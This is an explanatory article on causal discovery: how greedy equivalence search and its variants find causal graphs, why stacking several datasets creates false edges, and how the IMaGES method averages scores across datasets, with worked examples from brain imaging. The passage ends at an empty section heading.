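# Finding one causal graph from several datasets, and from several neural networks

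## Causal graphs and how greedy equivalence search finds them

Causal discovery is the inference of causes and effects from data that usually don't come from experiments. Its result is a causal graph, a diagram with one node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Often several datasets record the same variables. The clinical study *Causal discovery replicates symptomatic and functional interrelations of posttraumatic stress* used five cohorts of patients, including civilians, veterans and active-duty soldiers, and searched for a graph of posttraumatic stress and related outcomes in each cohort separately. If the same causes are at work in all five cohorts, one graph describes them all, and a search that used all five datasets at once would have more data to find it with. Such a search is called pooled causal discovery. One version, IMaGES, extends greedy equivalence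 search (GES) from a single dataset to several by running it on a score combined across them.

### What a causal graph asserts

A directed acyclic graph (DAG) is a set of nodes joined by arrows in which no path along the arrows returns to its starting point. In a causal DAG, an arrow X → Y means that X directly causes Y. If someone changed X while holding every other variable in the graph fixed, Y would respond. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. If smoking causes tar deposits and tar deposits cause cancer, smoking is an indirect cause of cancer in a graph that includes tar and a direct cause in one that omits it. The direct causes of a variable are its parents, and the rule by which its value depends on them is its mechanism. In the most common model, the linear Gaussian one, each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus independent, normally distributed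 noise. The ban on cycles is restrictive because many natural systems contain feedback, and *D'ya like DAGs?* (Vowels, Camgoz and Bowden, 2021), a survey of the field, warns that ignoring feedback can bias the result.

Three assumptions connect such a graph to data. The causal Markov condition is that each variable, given the values of its parents, is independent of all variables it does not affect, directly or indirectly. In the chain X → Y → Z, let X be rainfall, Y soil moisture and Z crop growth. Rainfall and growth are correlated, but among fields with equal soil moisture, rainfall gives no further information about growth. X and Z are therefore dependent, but independent given Y. In the graph X → Y ← Z, X and Z are independent, but dependent given Y. For example, let X be a flat battery, Z an empty tank, and Y a car's failure to start. The two faults are unrelated, but among cars that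 fail to start, those with a good battery are more likely to have an empty tank. A node where two arrows meet, such as Y, is called a collider.

Faithfulness is the converse assumption: every independence in the data comes from the graph, and none from effects that happen to cancel. Suppose each unit of X raises Y by 0.5, each unit of Y raises Z by 0.6, and each unit of X also directly lowers Z by 0.3. The indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the total effect is zero and X and Z are uncorrelated, although X affects Z both directly and through Y. Ejaz and Bareinboim (2025), in *Less Greedy Equivalence Search*, give the usual defence that distributions with exact cancellations form a set of measure zero. They add that without faithfulness no data could rule out the graph in which every pair of variables is joined. Near-cancellation is not especially unlikely, though, and in a sample of ordinary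 size it looks much like independence.

The third assumption is that no two variables in the graph share a common cause outside it. If an unrecorded variable H causes both X and Z, the two are correlated, and a method restricted to DAGs over the recorded variables tends to join them with an edge that doesn't represent a causal effect. Vowels and colleagues call this assumption strong and often inappropriate. The posttraumatic stress study avoided this assumption by using a search that allows for unrecorded variables, but such a search gives a less definite answer.

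Even when all three assumptions hold, data of this kind may not determine a single graph. The chain X → Y → Z, the reversed chain X ← Y ← Z and the fork X ← Y → Z all imply only that X and Z are independent given Y. These three graphs form a Markov equivalence class, the set of all DAGs that imply the same conditional independences. Two DAGs belong to the same class exactly when they join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders with unjoined parents. The graph X → Y ← Z is therefore the only member of its class. A CPDAG (completed partially directed acyclic graph) represents a class, with an arrow where all members agree on the direction and a plain line where they differ. The CPDAG of the chain is X — Y — Z, and that of the collider is X → Y ← Z. Without interventions or further assumptions about the form of the mechanisms, one can recover at most the CPDAG.

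### Scoring an edge

GES is a score-based method. It assigns every candidate graph a number and looks for the graph with the best one. The usual score is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which *Synthetic but Not Realistic* (2026), a study of artificial medical records, uses with GES in the form

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln n.

Here L is the likelihood of the data under the graph with its best-fitting parameters, k is the number of free parameters, and n is the number of rows. A lower score is better. Many papers on GES multiply the score by −½, so that higher is better, but this doesn't change how the graphs rank.

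In a linear Gaussian model, the fit term for a variable Y is n times the logarithm of its unexplained variance, plus a constant. If X has correlation r with Y, making X the only parent of Y multiplies the unexplained variance by 1 − r². This improves the fit by −n ln(1 − r²), and the penalty for the extra parameter is ln n. The search adds the edge only if the improvement exceeds the penalty. With n = 100 rows, the penalty is ln 100 = 4.6. Correlations of 0.1 and 0.2 improve the fit by 1.0 and 4.1, so the search leaves the edge out. A correlation of 0.3 improves it by 9.4, so the search adds the edge. The break-even correlation is about 0.21. With 10,000 rows, the penalty only doubles, to 9.2, while the improvement for a given r is a hundred times larger, so the break-even correlation drops to 0.03.

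If Y already has parents, the same formula applies with the partial correlation of X and Y given those parents, which is the correlation that remains after removing the parents' linear influence. BIC is a sum of terms, one for each variable and its parents, so adding an arrow into Y changes only the term for Y. Because the correlation of X with Y equals that of Y with X, the graphs X → Y and Y → X get the same score. More generally, all graphs in an equivalence class have the same BIC. *Challenges and Opportunities with Causal Discovery Algorithms*, an application to Alzheimer's disease, makes the same observation about three variables, where both chains and the fork have the same likelihood and the collider has a different one.

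### The search

Scoring every graph is feasible only for the smallest problems, because the number of DAGs grows from 25 on three variables to about 4 × 10¹⁸ on ten. GES instead moves through equivalence classes one edge at a time.

Greedy equivalence search starts from the graph with no edges. In the forward phase, it considers every way to add one arrow to any DAG in the current equivalence class without creating a cycle. It moves to the class of the resulting DAG that improves the score most, and repeats until no addition improves the score. The backward phase does the same with deletions. The output is the CPDAG of the final class. Many implementations add a phase that reverses arrows, which is unnecessary in theory but helps in practice.

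Suppose 100 rows from the chain X → Y → Z have sample correlations of exactly 0.5 for X and Y, 0.5 for Y and Z, and 0.25 for X and Z. From the empty graph, joining X and Y improves BIC by 28.8 − 4.6 = 24.2, and so does joining Y and Z. Joining X and Z would also improve it, by 1.8, although the true graph has no such edge. GES takes one of the two large gains, say X — Y. Attaching Z to Y then improves BIC by 17.7 if Y becomes a collider and by 24.2 if it does not, so GES chooses the latter. X and Z now have zero partial correlation given Y, so joining them would worsen BIC by 4.6. The search stops at X — Y — Z, which is correct.

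With data from the collider X → Y ← Z, where X and Z each have a correlation of 0.5 with Y and 0 with each other, the first step is the same. At the second step, Z explains more of Y after accounting for X, with a partial correlation of 0.58. The collider improves the score by 35.9, compared with 24.2 for the alternative. GES therefore returns both arrows pointing at Y, inferring their directions from how well the data fit a graph in which Y has two parents.

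The backward phase had no edges to remove in either example. It removes an edge like X — Z in the chain when the forward phase inserted that edge early to represent an indirect connection and later insertions made it redundant.

Greedy search loses little accuracy on problems small enough to compare it with exhaustive search. *Score-based Greedy Search for Structure Identification of Partially Observed Linear Causal Models* (2025) describes a related greedy search that allows for hidden variables. With seven observed variables, it took 14 seconds and reached an F1 score of 0.88, while exhaustive search took an hour and a half and reached 0.89. The F1 score falls when edges are wrongly included or left out, and a perfect score is 1. With eight variables, exhaustive search needed more than 100 hours.

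### What the guarantee covers

Chickering (2002), in *Optimal Structure Identification With Greedy Search*, proved that with unlimited data the two phases end at the true equivalence class. The theorem assumes that the rows are independent draws from a single distribution, and that this distribution is Markov and faithful to some DAG over the recorded variables. The score must also be locally consistent, which means that, given enough data, adding X → Y improves the score if X and Y are dependent given the current parents of Y, and worsens it if they are independent. BIC has this property for linear Gaussian models and for discrete variables with full probability tables. Reading the arrows as causes also requires that there are no hidden common causes.

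The proof follows the two phases. When the forward phase stops, no insertion improves the score, so each variable is independent of each non-effect given its parents. Under faithfulness, independence from each of them separately implies independence from all of them together. Every independence that the graph implies is then true of the data, and the graph's only possible error is having too many edges. During the backward phase, a deletion that implied a false independence would worsen the score, so GES never makes one. If a superfluous edge remained at the end, some DAG in the current class would contain an edge whose removal keeps every implied independence true. This follows from a conjecture of Christopher Meek that Chickering proved. Removing that edge would reduce the number of parameters and improve the score, so the search would not have stopped.

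Composition is the property that a variable independent of each of several others separately is also independent of them all together, and it can fail. For example, if Y is 1 exactly when two fair coins land differently, Y is independent of each coin but determined by the pair. No single edge would improve the score, so GES would return an empty graph.

*Finding Optimal Bayesian Networks* (Chickering and Meek, 2002) examines how GES behaves when no DAG over the recorded variables fits perfectly, for instance because some variables are hidden or the sample is selected. If composition still holds, GES is guaranteed to end at a model that can represent the distribution exactly and has no sub-model that can. Several such models may exist, and some have more parameters than necessary. Chickering and Meek simulated one structure with a hidden variable and one with selection, at 17 sample sizes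 from 10 to 655,360. Larger samples made GES more likely to reach a model of the guaranteed kind. Among the runs that did, GES found the model with the fewest parameters only about three quarters of the time for the first structure and half the time for the second, whatever the sample size.

Test-based search is older than score-based search, and its standard example is the PC algorithm. PC starts from the graph in which every pair of variables is joined. It removes an edge when a statistical test finds the two variables independent given some set of others, and then directs edges by finding colliders. Under assumptions similar to those of GES, it has a similar large-sample guarantee. *High-dimensional consistency in score-based and hybrid structure learning* (Nandy, Hauser and Maathuis, 2015) showed that in Gaussian data each step of GES amounts to a test of whether a partial correlation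 is zero. The BIC penalty sets the significance level of that test, which tightens as the sample grows, from roughly 0.03 at 100 rows to 0.002 at 10,000, while a PC user typically fixes a level such as 0.05. Some variants of GES also use ideas from test-based search. *From Guess2Graph* (2025) describes one, published by Chickering in 2020, that prefers steps conditioning on few variables because small conditioning sets give more reliable estimates. For pooling, the practical advantage of score-based search is that scores are numbers, which are easy to combine across datasets.

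### Errors on finite samples

With real sample sizes, most of the mistakes GES makes are extra edges. Either the true graph no longer has the best score, or it does and the search fails to reach it. *Extremely Greedy Equivalence Search* (Nazaret and Blei, 2024) tested which explanation was right on 90 simulated datasets with 10 to 100 variables, and the true graph consistently scored better than the graph GES returned. The search inserted more edges than the backward phase could remove and got stuck in local optima, which are graphs that no single permitted step improves.

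A small example from Ejaz and Bareinboim shows how GES adds the surplus edges. In a four-variable graph, X₁ and Y are independent given Z, and GES has so far joined only Z and Y. If that edge points Z → Y, then Y already has Z as a parent, and adding X₁ → Y worsens the score. If it points Y → Z, then Y has no parents to explain its correlation with X₁, and adding X₁ → Y improves the score. GES considers both directions and makes whichever insertion scores highest overall. In 100 simulated datasets of 1,000 rows, the correct edge between X₁ and Z scored higher than the false edge X₁ → Y in 69 and lower in 31.

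More data can increase the error of GES. With 50 variables and an average of three parents per variable, Nazaret and Blei found that the error grew once the sample passed about 10,000 rows. On a 15-variable graph, they tested samples of up to 100 million rows, and the error rose and eventually fell again. They suspect the cause is the penalty, which shrinks relative to the fit as n grows. By the break-even correlations above, a leftover correlation of 0.03 is enough to justify an edge at 10,000 rows, even while the graph around it is still wrong. These results are consistent with Chickering's theorem, which doesn't specify how much data is enough. Multiplying the penalty by up to ten helped GES and larger factors hurt it, but no setting made it perform as well as a better search.

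Nazaret and Blei propose a better search, XGES, which tries deletions first. At each step, it makes the deletion that most improves the score. If no deletion improves it, XGES considers turning an arrow, and if that doesn't help either, it considers an insertion. A deletion can improve the score by at most the penalty for one parameter, which is usually less than a good insertion gains, so a search that always took the best step of any kind would leave nearly all deletions until the end. Chickering tried such a search in 2002, and it performed about as well as GES. Once the search finishes, the full version of XGES deletes one edge at a time, reruns the search with that edge forbidden, and keeps the result if the score is better. XGES keeps the large-sample guarantee of GES. In simulations, it was more accurate than GES on graphs with about two or more parents per variable and equally accurate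 on sparser ones. It was also up to 10 times faster, and the simpler version without forced deletions was up to 30 times faster. Speed matters because GES becomes slow above about 50 variables, according to the tutorial *Causal discovery methods in psychological research*. FGES, the popular accelerated version of GES, was slightly less accurate than GES in Nazaret and Blei's tests because one of its shortcuts skips valid insertions.

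Ejaz and Bareinboim changed the insertions instead. They first proved that, in the large-sample limit, GES reaches the true class through any sequence of steps that improve the score, even if they are not the best steps available. Their algorithm, Less Greedy Equivalence Search (LGES), does not join two variables if it has found a way of joining them that worsens the score, because this is evidence that the two are independent given some set of other variables. The stricter rule, ConservativeInsert, looks through the possible ways of joining a pair and drops the pair at the first one that worsens the score. The milder rule, SafeInsert, checks against a single DAG from the current class. With 10,000 rows, LGES was up to 10 times faster than GES. ConservativeInsert also cut errors by up to half, to about 30 wrong edges on average in graphs with 150 variables and 300 edges. Only SafeInsert has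 a proof of correctness in the large-sample limit.

The ranking changes with less data. The table gives averages for graphs with 100 variables and about 200 edges. The structural Hamming distance (SHD) is the number of edges one must add, remove or reverse to turn the estimated graph into the true one. The last three columns break down the SHD for 1,000 rows of data.

| Method | SHD, 500 rows | SHD, 1,000 rows | Surplus edges | Missing edges | Wrong direction |
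|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GES | 100.9 | 76.7 | 55.6 | 0.2 | 20.9 |
| LGES, SafeInsert | 97.3 | 71.5 | 53.8 | 0.3 | 17.4 |
| LGES, ConservativeInsert | 75.2 | 53.4 | 43.7 | 0.4 | 9.3 |
| PC | 47.0 | 40.6 | 16.6 | 8.3 | 15.8 |

PC has the lowest total here, but it misses eight true edges, while the score-based methods miss almost none. At 10,000 rows it falls behind even GES in graphs of similar density. The best method therefore depends on the sample size and the kind of error one can tolerate. The provably correct version of LGES improves only modestly on GES at these sizes, and most of the gain comes from the version without the proof.

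All these figures come from simulated linear Gaussian data, which fits the score's assumptions exactly. On a real dataset of 853 measurements of 11 signalling molecules in cells, GES and both versions of LGES returned the same equivalence class. On a ready-made version of the data from the online repository bnlearn, in which each value is low, medium or high, that class missed 9 of the 17 edges in the accepted reference graph and contained no false ones. A problem with 11 variables may be too small for GES to make the search errors that XGES and LGES correct. The missing edges were due to the data or the assumptions, and the better search did not recover them.

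### Kinds of dataset

GES needs only a table with variables as columns, and the variables need not be measured directly. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) first recovers hidden variables from data and then runs GES on them. GES can therefore also be applied to the inside of a neural network. Each column might hold the activations of one internal feature, such as one found by a sparse autoencoder, and each row would correspond to one input to the network.

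Pooled searches were first used on brain scans from several people. A functional brain scan yields one table per person, with a column for each brain region and a row for each successive moment of recorded activity. Each table is short and noisy. A natural assumption is that the regions influence one another along the same routes in everyone, though more strongly in some people than in others. This is the common-graph assumption, which holds that all datasets come from the same causal graph but the strengths of the effects may differ.

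Neural networks also supply tables of this form. A checkpoint is a copy of a network's weights saved during training, so a single training run can provide dozens of datasets, one per checkpoint. A seed is the random number that fixes a run's starting weights and the order of its training data. Runs that differ only in their seeds are the closest equivalent to several people of the same kind. A table can also have one row per model, with columns for the model's scores on tests of different capabilities. Developers usually make such models by fine-tuning, which means training an existing base model further on narrower data. The models descended from each base form a separate dataset.

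## Why stacking the datasets together gives wrong graphs

The simplest way to search several datasets at once is to concatenate them, stacking their rows into one table and running GES on it. If all the datasets come from the same distribution, this works and gives the search more data. The common-graph assumption is weaker than assuming a single distribution, because it allows effects to be stronger in some datasets than in others. When effects differ in this way, the stacked rows come from a mixture of distributions, and variables that are independent in every dataset can be dependent in the mixture.

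### The mixture of records

Suppose two datasets of equal size record the binary variables X and Y, which are independent within each dataset. Each variable is 1 with probability 0.9 in the first dataset and 0.1 in the second. The correct graph for both datasets has no edge. In the stacked table, each variable is 1 half the time, so if they were independent, both would be 1 in 25% of rows. Instead, both are 1 in 41% of rows, the average of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. This is because a row with X = 1 probably came from the first dataset, where Y is usually 1 too. With only 100 stacked rows, an edge between X and Y would improve the fit by about 44, against a BIC penalty of 4.6, so GES would add it.

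In *Notes on the Theory of Association of Attributes in Statistics* (1903), the statistician Yule warned of fallacies from "the mixing of distinct records". Yule imagined a trait that parents do not pass on, found in half of fathers and sons but only a tenth of mothers and daughters. In an equal mix of father–son and mother–daughter pairs, parent and child both have the trait in 13% of pairs, while independence would give 9%, so the trait looks inherited.

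Let k be the fraction of rows from the first dataset. Let p₁ and q₁ be the probabilities there that X and Y are 1, and p₂ and q₂ the probabilities in the second dataset. If X and Y are independent in each dataset, Yule's general formula amounts to

P(X = 1 and Y = 1) − P(X = 1) P(Y = 1) = k(1 − k)(p₁ − p₂)(q₁ − q₂),

with the probabilities on the left taken over the stacked table. The result is zero only if one of the variables has the same probability in both datasets. Yule applied this to trials of an antitoxin on patients of both sexes. If women die more often and men receive the drug more often, the drug will appear to work even if it does nothing. Treating the same proportion of each sex removes the false association. For continuous variables, Yule cites a similar result by Karl Pearson: stacking two uncorrelated records creates a correlation unless at least one variable has the same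 mean in both.

Simpson's paradox is better known than Yule's effect. *On meta-analyses of imaging data and the mixture of records* (Ramsey, Spirtes and Glymour, 2011) describes it as the converse, where variables that are dependent in every subgroup are independent overall. Simpson's paradox requires special proportions, whereas Yule's effect occurs for most combinations of distributions.

The dataset a row came from acts as an unrecorded common cause of X and Y, so stacking can violate the assumption of no hidden common causes even when each dataset satisfies it. One remedy is to record each row's dataset as an extra variable, which some methods also use to find the direction of effects.

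The false edge can also remove correct arrows from the output. Suppose two binary datasets both come from the collider X → Y ← Z, but with different probabilities. X and Z are independent in each dataset but generally dependent in the stacked data, so with enough data a correct search joins all three pairs. Every DAG that joins all three pairs belongs to the same equivalence class, so the output has no arrows, whereas searching either dataset alone would have found both.

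### Effects of different strength

Gaussian variables with equal means avoid this problem, because a correlation that is zero in every dataset remains zero in the stack. Partial correlations can still go wrong. Take the chain X → Y → Z, with every variable standardised to mean 0 and variance 1 in each dataset. Both coefficients are 0.8 in the first dataset and 0.2 in the second. The correlation of X and Z is the product of the coefficients, so it is 0.64 in the first and 0.04 in the second. Stacking equal numbers of rows averages the correlations:

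| | X and Y | Y and Z | X and Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Second dataset | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Stacked | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

A chain with two correlations of 0.5 would give X and Z a correlation of 0.25, but in the stacked data it is 0.34. The partial correlation of X and Z given Y is therefore (0.34 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.12, although it is zero in each dataset. Once there are a little over 400 stacked rows, GES adds a false edge between X and Z.

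The excess of 0.09 is the covariance of the two coefficients across the datasets, and it arises because the dataset with the stronger first effect also has the stronger second. If the second coefficient were 0.5 in both datasets, the excess would be zero and stacking would do no harm. If the strong effects were in different datasets, with coefficients of 0.8 and 0.2 in one and 0.2 and 0.8 in the other, the partial correlation would be −0.12 and the search would again add the edge.

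Stacking can also hide true edges. An effect of 0.5 in one dataset and −0.5 in the other averages to zero. An effect present in only one dataset also becomes harder to detect. Suppose X and Y have a correlation of 0.15 in one 500-row dataset and 0 in another. In the first dataset, the edge improves the fit by 11.4 against a penalty of 6.2, so GES adds it. In the stack, the correlation is 0.075, the improvement is 5.6 and the penalty is 6.9, so GES leaves the edge out.

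### The dispute over merged brain studies

These problems led to a dispute in brain imaging. Neumann, Fox and colleagues (2009), in *Learning partially directed functional networks from meta-analysis imaging data*, merged results from more than 500 studies. Each row of their data represented a contrast, a comparison of brain activity between two conditions, and each column recorded whether a region was active. They searched four groups of 5 to 10 regions, with 196 to 569 rows per group, and repeated each search on 100 random samples of the rows. They kept the edges that appeared in more than half of the searches. They interpreted the arrows only as a summary of which regions' activities depend on one another, not as causes.

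To test the method, Neumann and colleagues simulated binary data from two pairs of graphs on four variables. They drew 1,000 rows from each graph and mixed each pair's samples in various proportions. When one graph supplied most of the rows, the search recovered that graph's edges. When the proportions were about equal, it recovered the union graph, which contains every edge from either graph, though it missed one edge in one of the pairs.

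Ramsey and colleagues replied that this success depended on the examples. In one example, the union already joined four of the six pairs of variables, so the search could make at most two false connections. For the other, they argued from Yule's result that the merged distribution fits only a graph in which every pair of variables is joined. A correct search would return that graph given enough data, so the search found the union only because of the particular sample size, example and search procedure.

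They also objected that the union would be misleading even if the search found it reliably. Suppose that in one experiment X affects Y and Z is unconnected, while in another Y affects Z and X is unconnected. The union is X → Y → Z, which suggests that X and Z are associated, but they are independent in both experiments. With Gaussian data and equal means, GES wouldn't return this union. X and Z are uncorrelated in the stacked data, while both are correlated with Y, so GES would return the collider X → Y ← Z, which reverses the arrow from the second experiment.

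For a harder test, Ramsey and colleagues generated 20 random graphs, each with eight binary variables and eight edges, and merged the data from pairs of graphs. They ran GES and a cautious version of the PC algorithm on 100 resampled tables per pair. Like Neumann and colleagues, they kept edges found in at least half the runs. For the merged data, they counted an edge as correct if it belonged to either graph's equivalence class. The table shows the average results for GES.

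| Data | Joined pairs: correct | False | Missed | Directions included: correct | False | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dataset, 500 rows | 4.80 | 0.00 | 3.20 | 3.40 | 1.20 | 4.60 |
| One dataset, 1,000 rows | 5.00 | 0.15 | 3.00 | 3.50 | 1.40 | 4.50 |
| Two datasets, 500 rows each | 3.98 | 0.71 | 11.34 | 2.14 | 2.52 | 13.18 |

GES found fewer true connections from two merged datasets than from one dataset alone. It missed about three quarters of the connections in the union, compared with three of eight in a single graph. About half of the edges it returned were false, counting edges with the wrong direction as false. The other algorithm did about as badly.

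At this sample size, merging mainly caused missed edges and wrong directions. False connections, which Yule's argument predicts for large samples, were less common, making up about 15% of the connections returned. The graphs in each pair were random and shared few edges, so the simulation does not measure how badly stacking performs when the datasets have the same graph.

In their rejoinder, *Exploring functional relations between brain regions from fMRI meta-analysis data* (2011), Neumann and colleagues argued that their method gives valid results for data from a single type of experiment. They accepted that it has theoretical limitations for mixed data, but reported further simulations with error rates "at acceptable levels". In *Graphical models, potential outcomes and causal inference* (2011), Lindquist and Sobel agreed with the criticism of the original method but also doubted that directed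 graphs are generally useful for estimating causal effects.

The two sides' claims are partly compatible, because the first concerns unlimited data and the second concerns samples of ordinary size. Ramsey and colleagues note that with 1,000 rows from each dataset, standard searches correctly find no association between two independent binary variables if their probabilities are similar in both datasets. The searches find a false association if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2 in one dataset and 0.2 and 0.9 in the other. If both variables' probabilities average 0.5 over the stack, adding the false edge improves the BIC score in a stack of 2,000 rows once both probabilities differ between datasets by about 0.25. At 100,000 rows, a difference of about 0.1 is enough. An acceptable error rate in a small sample may therefore not hold in a larger one.

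Later theory supports the criticism. *Interventional Causal Discovery in a Mixture of DAGs* (2024) calls two variables an "emergent pair" if no dataset's own graph joins them but they remain dependent in the mixture whatever one conditions on. In *Causal Structure Discovery from Distributions Arising from Mixtures of DAGs*, Saeed, Panigrahi and Uhler (2020) show that FCI, a relative of PC that allows for hidden variables, can recover a union of the graphs. This requires faithfulness and a single ordering of the variables, from causes to effects, that fits all the graphs. Besides the original edges, their union has edges between variables whose mechanisms differ.

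Mixing datasets can create statistical support for a false edge and remove it from a true one, so an ordinary search on the mixed data may not recover the union. Some researchers still assume that it does. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) justifies this assumption by saying that standard algorithms include every statistically supported edge to avoid missing true causes.

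With real data it is often hard to tell which has happened. *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (2026) combined two groups of patients from the Swiss Paraplegic Center, with 250 and 266 rows, and found three variables connected to length of hospital stay. These connections appeared at most 17% of the time in repeated searches on resampled data from each group alone. The larger sample may have revealed weak but real effects, or the groups may differ in both length of stay and the other variables, as in Yule's example. The combined search may also have left out variables, recorded in only one group, that explain the connections.

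### When stacking is harmless

Stacking does no harm if the datasets share a graph and at most one variable's mechanism differs between them. The joint distribution is a product with one factor per mechanism. If only one factor varies, mixing the datasets averages that factor and leaves the others unchanged, so the pooled distribution still satisfies the causal Markov condition for the same graph. This holds for both binary and continuous variables.

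Ramsey and colleagues give a condition for linear models in which several mechanisms differ across datasets. They treat each coefficient as an extra variable, so in the chain X → Y → Z, the coefficient of X → Y is a cause of Y and the coefficient of Y → Z is a cause of Z. If the two coefficients vary independently, one can omit them from the graph, and X and Z remain independent given Y. If they are correlated, Y and Z have a hidden common source of variation. Y is a collider between X and the coefficient of X → Y, so conditioning on Y connects X to that coefficient and, through its correlation with the other coefficient, to Z.

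The same reasoning covers datasets with different graphs, because a missing edge is an edge with a coefficient of zero. The union of the graphs is correct for the stack if it has no cycles and the coefficients vary independently. The coefficients are never independent when there are two datasets and each has a different one of the edges X → Y and Y → Z, because one coefficient is zero exactly when the other is not. Adding a dataset with both edges and one with neither, with all four in equal proportions, makes the coefficients independent and the union graph correct.

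For binary variables, they also give a necessary condition. Suppose X and Y are independent given Z in both datasets. X and Y remain independent given Z in the stacked data only if, for each value of Z, either X or Y has the same conditional probability in both datasets. Two datasets with different mechanisms for both variables will rarely satisfy this.

Ramsey and colleagues consider independent coefficients plausible but not certain for healthy people doing the same task. They are more wary of combining patients who share a diagnosis such as schizophrenia, because several connections may be altered together in a subgroup of patients. Even among healthy people, the assumption fails if some people have stronger effects throughout the brain than others, as in the example with coefficients of 0.8 and 0.2.

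Independence also helps only when there are many datasets. With ten datasets of 1,000 rows each, and coefficients drawn independently with the same spread as in that example, chance typically leaves a partial correlation of about 0.04 between X and Z. That exceeds the break-even value of 0.03 for 10,000 rows, so GES would often add the false edge anyway.

### What centring and standardising repair

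Centring subtracts each dataset's own mean from every variable before stacking, which removes false correlations caused by different means. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated with variance 1 in two datasets of equal size, but both means are 1 higher in the second, their correlation in the stack is 0.2 without centring and zero with it. Centring does not help when effects differ in strength between datasets, since the variables in the Gaussian chain already had mean zero. It also does not help with categorical data, because subtracting a mean from zeros and ones leaves numbers that are no longer categories. For continuous variables that are not Gaussian, Ramsey and colleagues knew of no conditions that make stacking safe.

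Standardising also divides each variable by its standard deviation within the dataset. This is useful if laboratories record a variable in different units, since a change of units changes the coefficients on both sides of that variable. But it does not make the coefficients equal across datasets, and it can create new differences. Suppose both coefficients of the chain are 1 in two datasets, the noise in Y and Z has standard deviation 1, and X has standard deviation 0.5 in the first dataset and 3 in the second. With centring alone, the partial correlation of X and Z given Y is zero in the stack, as it should be. Standardising changes the coefficients to 0.45 and 0.75 in the first dataset and 0.95 and 0.95 in the second. Because both coefficients are now larger in the second dataset, the partial correlation becomes 0.07, which is enough to produce a false edge once the stack has about 1,500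 rows.

It is more reliable to search for one graph while letting each dataset have its own coefficients. *Using Mixed-Effects Models to Learn Bayesian Networks from Related Data Sets* (Scutari, 2022) does this with a model that estimates the coefficients separately but pulls them towards a common average. This model was more accurate than either ignoring the differences between datasets or estimating each dataset's coefficients independently, especially when samples were small or of unequal size. Methods that use a pooled score, such as IMaGES, also keep the datasets separate.

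## Averaging scores across datasets: the IMaGES method

Independent Multiple-sample Greedy Equivalence Search (IMaGES) fits each candidate graph to every dataset separately, without combining the datasets into one table. It averages the resulting scores and uses GES to search for the graph with the best average. Ramsey, Hanson and colleagues introduced the method in *Six problems for causal inference from fMRI* (2010). Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. One of the six problems was how to find a single graph for a group of people whose brains differ.

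### The pooled score

For m datasets of n rows each, the score of a graph G is

IMscore = −(2/m) Σ ln L(Dᵢ, G) + c k ln n,

and lower is better. L(Dᵢ, G) is the likelihood of dataset i under G, with the coefficients and noise variances that fit that dataset best. The sum runs over all m datasets, k is the number of free parameters G has in one dataset, and c is a constant that scales the penalty. With one dataset and c = 1, the score is ordinary BIC.

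The datasets share only the graph, and each has its own coefficients. For example, *Effective connectivity among the working memory regions during preparation* (Manelis and Reder, 2014) applied IMaGES to data from 16 people doing a memory task. IMaGES found an edge between two brain regions at the front of the right hemisphere. The edge's coefficient averaged 0.94 across the 16 people, with a standard deviation of 0.3.

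Multiplying IMscore by m gives −2 Σ ln L(Dᵢ, G) + c m k ln n. This is nearly the BIC of one large model with m separate sets of coefficients, but BIC would use the total number of rows, mn, inside the logarithm. With three datasets of 100 rows and c = 1, IMaGES penalizes each coefficient by 4.6, slightly less than the 5.7 BIC would use.

As with ordinary BIC, an edge improves the fit in dataset i by −n ln(1 − rᵢ²), where rᵢ is the correlation or partial correlation in that dataset. The search adds the edge if the mean of these gains exceeds the penalty, c ln n. The table shows two possible edges in three datasets of 100 rows, where the penalty is 4.6.

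| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Mean gain | Added? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First edge: correlation | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.28 | | |
| First edge: gain | 9.4 | 1.0 | 8.2 | 6.2 | Yes |
| Second edge: correlation | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.05 | | |
| Second edge: gain | 5.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.8 | No |

IMaGES adds the first edge, which a search of dataset 2 alone would leave out, and omits the second, which a search of dataset 1 alone would add. Both decisions are reasonable under the common-graph assumption, because a correlation of 0.10 in 100 rows is weak evidence of no effect, and a correlation of 0.22 that doesn't appear in the other two datasets is probably due to chance.

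### The search, step by step

The search runs the two phases of GES with a different score. For each candidate edge addition or removal, it computes the change in score in every dataset, averages the changes, and takes the step with the best average. The output is a single CPDAG for all the datasets.

IMaGES avoids the false edge between X and Z that stacking produced for the chain X → Y → Z, where both coefficients were 0.8 in one dataset and 0.2 in the other. Suppose each dataset has 100 rows and its sample correlations match these values exactly. Joining X and Y improves the fit by 102.2 in the first dataset and 4.1 in the second, which is 53.1 on average and 48.5 after the penalty. Joining Y and Z also improves the score by 48.5, and joining X and Z improves it by 21.8. IMaGES joins X and Y first. Attaching Z to Y then improves the score by 22.1 if Y becomes a collider and by 48.5 if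 it does not, so the search attaches Z without making Y a collider. X and Z now have zero partial correlation given Y in both datasets. Joining them would not improve the fit, and the penalty would lower the score by 4.6, so the search stops at X — Y — Z.

This answer is correct and would stay correct with any number of rows, whereas the stacked search gives a wrong answer beyond about 400. Searching the second dataset alone would have produced an empty graph, because its gains of 4.1 are smaller than the penalty. Averaging also avoids Yule's effect. If two binary variables are independent in each dataset, neither dataset supports an edge between them, even if their probabilities differ greatly between the datasets.

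Chickering's large-sample guarantee also holds for the averaged score. Suppose the number of datasets is fixed and each grows without limit. If X and Y are dependent given Y's current parents in at least one dataset, the mean gain grows in proportion to n and eventually exceeds the penalty, which grows only like ln n. If they are independent in every dataset, the mean gain stays small and the penalty exceeds it. The averaged score is therefore locally consistent, and the rest of the proof applies as before. Averaging also slightly relaxes the faithfulness assumption, because an effect that cancels in one dataset can still be detected in another. The guarantee assumes that the datasets share a graph. If they don't, a strong effect in one dataset can add an edge to the graph estimated for all of them. Methods for similar but not identical graphs address that case.

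### What more datasets do and don't improve

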